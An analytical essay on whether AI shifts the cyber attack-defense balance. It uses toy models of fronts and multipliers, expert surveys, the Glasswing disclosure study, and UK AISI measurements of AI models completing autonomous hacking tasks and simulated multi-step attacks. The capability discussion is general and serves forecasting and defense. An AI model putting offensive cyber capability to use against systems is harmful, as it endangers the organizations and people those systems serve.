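Suppose that dealing with a software flaw takes 100 days: 10 to find it, 10 to write a fix, and 80 to test and install the fix. If an AI does the first two jobs ten times faster, it has automated two of the three jobs, but the process still takes 82 days. Suppose also that a hospital goes from stopping 90% of attacks to stopping 94%, while criminals use AI to double their attempts from 100 a year to 200. The hospital's break-ins rise from 10 a year to 12, even though its defense has improved.

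Some forecasts that seem to conflict are therefore compatible. In a 2026 survey of 111 national security experts, reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 88% expected AI to bring significant or transformational gains in cyber defense, yet 57% expected it to shift the near-term balance in cybersecurity toward attackers. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that AI may let defenders work faster, more consistently and at larger scale. That forecast is about tasks, and it could come true even if the number of break-ins doesn't fall.

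*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) comes closer than most research to measuring successful attacks. It compares 13 large American organizations that had early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing with Chinese and Russian technology firms that couldn't use it. The organizations with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from about 1.4%, but the number exploited did not change.

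Those last two results are consistent. At the old rate, attackers would exploit 14 of every 1,000 disclosed flaws within a month. If disclosures rose to 2,800 and the rate fell to 0.5%, attackers would still exploit 14. So the lower rate doesn't show that attacks fell. It does suggest that the extra disclosures gave attackers little new to use, which eases a real worry. Mosk thinks defenders were finding flaws before attackers did. Some of the resulting fixes may prevent later attacks, though he couldn't see whether users installed them.

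He also found that outside researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws and had no access to the model, shifted their work to other companies. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Speeding up one group of defenders seems to have shifted human effort to code that the model hadn't reached. A forecast based only on the firms with access would leave out this benefit.

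### How the side that speeds up more can lose ground

AI can change the number of fronts as well as the strength of each side. In an invented example, AI triples the defender's strength, doubles the attacker's, and doubles the number of fronts because people use it to write more software. The defender would need four times its old strength to stay level, because it has to cover twice as many fronts against an attacker twice as strong. It has only three times as much, so its relative strength falls by a quarter. By the weakest-link formula that Paarporn and Marden give, a defender that began with a 0.75 chance of holding every front now has a 0.67 chance.

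The table changes one multiplier at a time.

| Defender's strength | Attacker's strength | Number of fronts | Defender's relative strength | Chance of holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | ×1 | ×1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| ×3 | ×2 | ×2 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| ×4 | ×2 | ×2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| ×2 | ×2 | ×2 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| ×3 | ×1 | ×2 | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| ×3 | ×3 | ×2 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| ×3 | ×2 | ×1 | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| ×3 | ×2 | ×3 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

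All three multipliers matter equally in proportional terms, since doubling the defender's strength exactly cancels a doubling of either of the others, but changing them by one whole step has different effects. Raising the defender's multiplier from 3 to 4 adds 0.08 to the defender's chance of holding, while cutting either of the other two from 2 to 1 adds 0.17, because that halves the force the defender faces.

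The number of fronts is probably the multiplier forecasters know least about, which makes it the most important one in practice. Debates about AI and security mostly compare the first two columns, and hardly anyone estimates the third. The number of fronts could rise or fall. Doubling the amount of software needn't double it if the new programs sit behind the same barriers as the old ones, and a hospital that retires an old application has one fewer front. But an AI agent that can read the hospital's email and pay its bills is a new front.

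The effect also depends on where the defender starts. With the original multipliers, a defender that began at 0.50 drops to 0.38, while one that began at 0.95 drops only to 0.93, so a well-defended bank could reasonably conclude from its own figures that AI had changed nothing.

A single multiplier for the defender also hides differences between fronts. Suppose nobody adds fronts, the attacker doubles its strength everywhere, and the defender starts with a 0.75 chance of holding all five of its equally strong fronts. AI triples the defender's strength on three fronts but does nothing for the other two, perhaps because the staff there can't judge its advice. The defender's average multiplier is 2.2, higher than the attacker's 2, but its chance of holding all five fronts falls to 0.70 in the version of the model with separate strengths for each specialty. Anyone forecasting a breadth role therefore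 needs to know where the speed-up is smallest.

### What experts expect

Guo and colleagues asked experts in AI and security how AI would affect the balance between attackers and defenders. Their scale runs from 0 (only attackers benefit) to 100 (only defenders benefit), with 50 as parity.

| Years ahead | Average answer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.2 | 25.3 |
| 5 | 43.6 | 21.2 |
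| 10 | 49.8 | 26.0 |

On average, the experts expected attackers to benefit more at first and the gap to close within ten years. That is slower than the writer Miessler's guess that defenders would take the lead between 2026 and 2028. The experts' ten-year forecasts varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26, so many of them must have expected a large advantage for one side or the other. Those forecasts cancelled out in the average.

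Those who thought AI would favor attackers mostly argued that one exploit is enough, or that defenders can tolerate fewer mistakes. Those who expected the gap to narrow pointed to defenders' money, data and early access to new models. About 29% thought AI would favor defenders even within two years. One of them made an argument close to the one from breadth, that AI could "democratize the easier side of security", such as filtering phishing emails, correcting bad settings and installing known fixes, which is where most attacks strike.

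The survey deserves only modest weight. The researchers emailed it to colleagues and asked them to pass it on, and 34 of the 129 people who opened it finished. The paper treats GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as the best models available, so the answers almost certainly predate Mythos Preview. The researchers also asked who benefits from AI, not whether break-ins will rise.

The experts also expected AI to automate attacks sooner than defenses. They rated a task 1 if AI could already do it, 2 if they expected AI to do it within two years, and 3 if they expected that in three to five years. Attacks on computer systems averaged 2.3, and defenses of those systems averaged 2.8. Attacks on people, such as fraud with faked voices, averaged 2.0, and defenses against them averaged 2.5.

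Some of that difference may come from how the tasks were worded. The defensive task with the longest timeline was fully automating root-cause analysis for *every* flaw, while one of the attack tasks required only one person to click on a malicious link.

### How fast are attacks and defenses improving?

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures how quickly AI is improving at attack skills. It rates hacking tasks by how long they take a human expert, then estimates the length of task that a model can finish 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. At those rates, the length would grow 2.8-fold or 5.9-fold in a year, respectively.

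Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt, so the test can no longer measure its limit. A later version of Mythos Preview finished a 32-step simulated attack in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten for the earlier version. Forecasters who wait for new model names before updating their forecasts could miss improvements of that size.

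Independent estimates of the pace are similar. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research, using ten professional security experts for comparison, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

These trends are in task length, and nobody knows how to convert them into the attacker's multiplier in the example above. A model that can finish tasks six times as long doesn't make a criminal six times as strong. UK AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, and its short tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack requires.

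Nobody seems to have published a matching trend for defensive tasks. The closest measure is the research group METR's measure of software engineering, from which UK AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. Writing a patch is software engineering, so defenders should be gaining quickly at that step, but attackers also write software and should be gaining too. The measure also doesn't cover installing patches. The systems in DARPA's contest patched a much larger share of the planted flaws in the final than in the semifinal, but two rounds of one contest are too few to establish a trend.

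A defensive trend would also need a stricter standard, because a model that succeeds at most individual tasks can still fail at one of the many that a breadth role requires. If the outcomes are independent, a model would have to secure each of the hospital's five fronts about 96% of the time to secure all five 80% of the time.

### Why attacks are easier to score

An attack test has a clear result because the model either reaches the hidden file or doesn't, and a single success proves that it can. Good defensive coverage is harder to confirm, because the absence of a breach could also mean that nobody attacked.

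A defender's score always depends partly on how hard the attackers tried. Anthropic entered Claude in seven contests in 2025. In one for high school students, which used fixed puzzles, Claude placed 297th out of 10,460 teams, and anyone can compare that with the other teams' results. In a college contest, teams spent eight hours protecting networks from live attackers. Claude came 10th of 28, but the attackers targeted it less aggressively than they targeted the human teams, so its rank is hard to interpret.

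Measuring an AI tool's effect on real organizations is harder still. Suppose 2% of hospitals suffer a serious break-in each year, and an AI tool would halve this to 1%. A trial would need to follow about 2,300 hospitals with the tool and 2,300 without it for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial of novices at RAND needed 157 people to test three complete attacks.

Researchers do have some tests of AI on defense. Guo and colleagues' tally of tests has 24 entries for defensive steps and 16 for offensive ones, with some tests appearing more than once. But 12 of the 24 are for finding flaws, which also helps attackers, and none is for installing fixes. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that tests of offense alone don't measure what AI does for defenders.

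This doesn't always exaggerate how well attackers do relative to defenders. A defensive tool can score well on alerts or planted flaws while unmonitored systems stay open to attack. The tally also includes no test of whether attackers can stay hidden after breaking in, one of the hardest parts of a real attack. Counts of real attacks are also biased, since, as Bengio and colleagues point out, a rise may partly reflect better detection. A defender who starts watching more systems will find more intruders and may appear to be doing worse.

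### Forecasting one field at a time

A better forecast starts with a particular defender and a particular kind of attacker. The forecaster lists the fronts, then estimates which skills each side is worst at and how long each will take to put AI to use, before predicting what will happen in that field. Each step involves something observable and could produce evidence against the argument that AI's breadth favors defenders.

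| Step | What to watch | What would count against the breadth argument |
|---|---|---|
| List the fronts | Systems in use, and the share whose records someone reads | New systems appear faster than the team can cover them |
| Estimate the weakest skills | Time outside testers need to break in on each front; complete attacks by amateurs on defended networks | The defender's worst front stays as weak as before, while amateurs start finishing whole attacks |
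| Estimate the delays | Days from a fix's release to its installation; months until attackers get an equally good model | Attackers' delays shrink and defenders' don't |
| Forecast the field | Successful attacks and losses, by the date they happened | Understaffed defenders with AI fall further behind well-staffed ones |

A study using outside testers can partly replace the trial with thousands of hospitals. If the same testers attack 50 hospitals before and after the hospitals adopt AI, researchers can see within months whether the hospitals' weakest points have become harder to breach. The testers should also have current AI, or the study will measure how well hospitals resist outdated attacks.

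The delays determine when each effect arrives, so a forecast can be right one year and wrong the next. In the three-multiplier example, if the attacker gets AI first, then the defender, and the extra fronts appear last, the defender's chance of holding falls from 0.75 to 0.50, rises to 0.83, and then settles at 0.67. Someone who checked at 0.83 would conclude that AI favors defenders, while someone who checked at 0.50 or 0.67 would conclude the opposite. Hospitals install fixes much more slowly than attackers get new models, so their low point could last a long time.

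Other fields have different fronts and delays. For fraud, a forecaster could list the payment methods, then track losses by the date of the scam and the share of payments covered by a delay or refund rule. For biology, they could track how many novices complete a whole laboratory sequence, rather than a single step, and how many days pass between the discovery of a pathogen and the first deliveries of a vaccine. A change in either of these biology measures should move the forecast much more than better scores on virology questions.

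The results in the last column of the table would count against the breadth argument for different reasons. If the hospital's weakest front stays weak because the model gives bad advice about pumps, that is evidence against the argument's first premise, that AI is competent across fields. If the advice is good but nobody has time to follow it, the problem is capacity, and the argument might still hold for a model that does the work itself. Researchers should record which of these happened, because otherwise defenders of the argument can explain away any failure as slow adoption.

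The strongest evidence against this argument would come from giving understaffed and well-staffed hospitals the same AI, making sure both use it, and testing them against the same attackers a year later. The argument predicts that the understaffed hospitals will improve more, especially in the areas where they started weakest. If the well-staffed hospitals improve more, AI is helping most where people already have expertise.

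### Is one general estimate enough?

There is a reasonable case for making a single estimate of which side AI favors across all fields. People in every field use the same few models, and a model that improves at one kind of task usually improves at others. Separate forecasts for many fields would each rest on very little data, and a forecaster with enough free choices can justify any conclusion. Criminals also move between fields. If banks get better at stopping fraud, some fraudsters may turn to ransomware, and a forecast for fraud alone would miss the rise in ransomware. Some decisions also apply to every field at once, such as whether a developer should release a model.

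Similar survey percentages can hide different obstacles. In the Institute for Security and Technology's expert survey, 57% expected AI to favor attackers in cybersecurity in the near term, and 52% said it favors offense in biological and chemical weapons. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the institute sees the bottleneck in cybersecurity as deploying defenses at scale rather than the technology. For an engineered disease, some respondents thought the main bottleneck was the attacker's ability to produce and spread the pathogen. A government relying on one combined estimate wouldn't know whether to fund security staff or controls on laboratory supplies.

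Even cybersecurity may be too broad for one estimate. CSET's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI will make offense or defense dominant there, and defenders differ too much for one. The Glasswing firms fixed the extra flaws as quickly as before, while the volunteers who maintain open-source software fell behind. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* predicts that attackers will overlook far fewer organizations with weak security, since they will need fewer people and can craft attacks more quickly against more targets. Small firms, which have most of the gaps, could suffer from this even as the average over all defenders improved, because large firms have most of the software.

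Another problem with averaging over fields is choosing the weights. If AI cut fraud losses by a tenth and raised the chance of an engineered pandemic by a tenth, a forecaster who weighted the two fields equally would report no change, though hardly anyone would accept that trade.

The two approaches can be combined. It is sensible for every field to use a general forecast of how fast models are improving and when attackers will get them, because these factors are shared. A field with little evidence of its own can also start from the general estimate and adjust it as evidence comes in. But the forecasts for different fields will then tend to be wrong at the same time. If models improve twice as fast as expected, the forecasts for cybersecurity, fraud and biology will all need revising together, and a planner who treats them as three independent risks will be too confident that at least one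 will turn out well.
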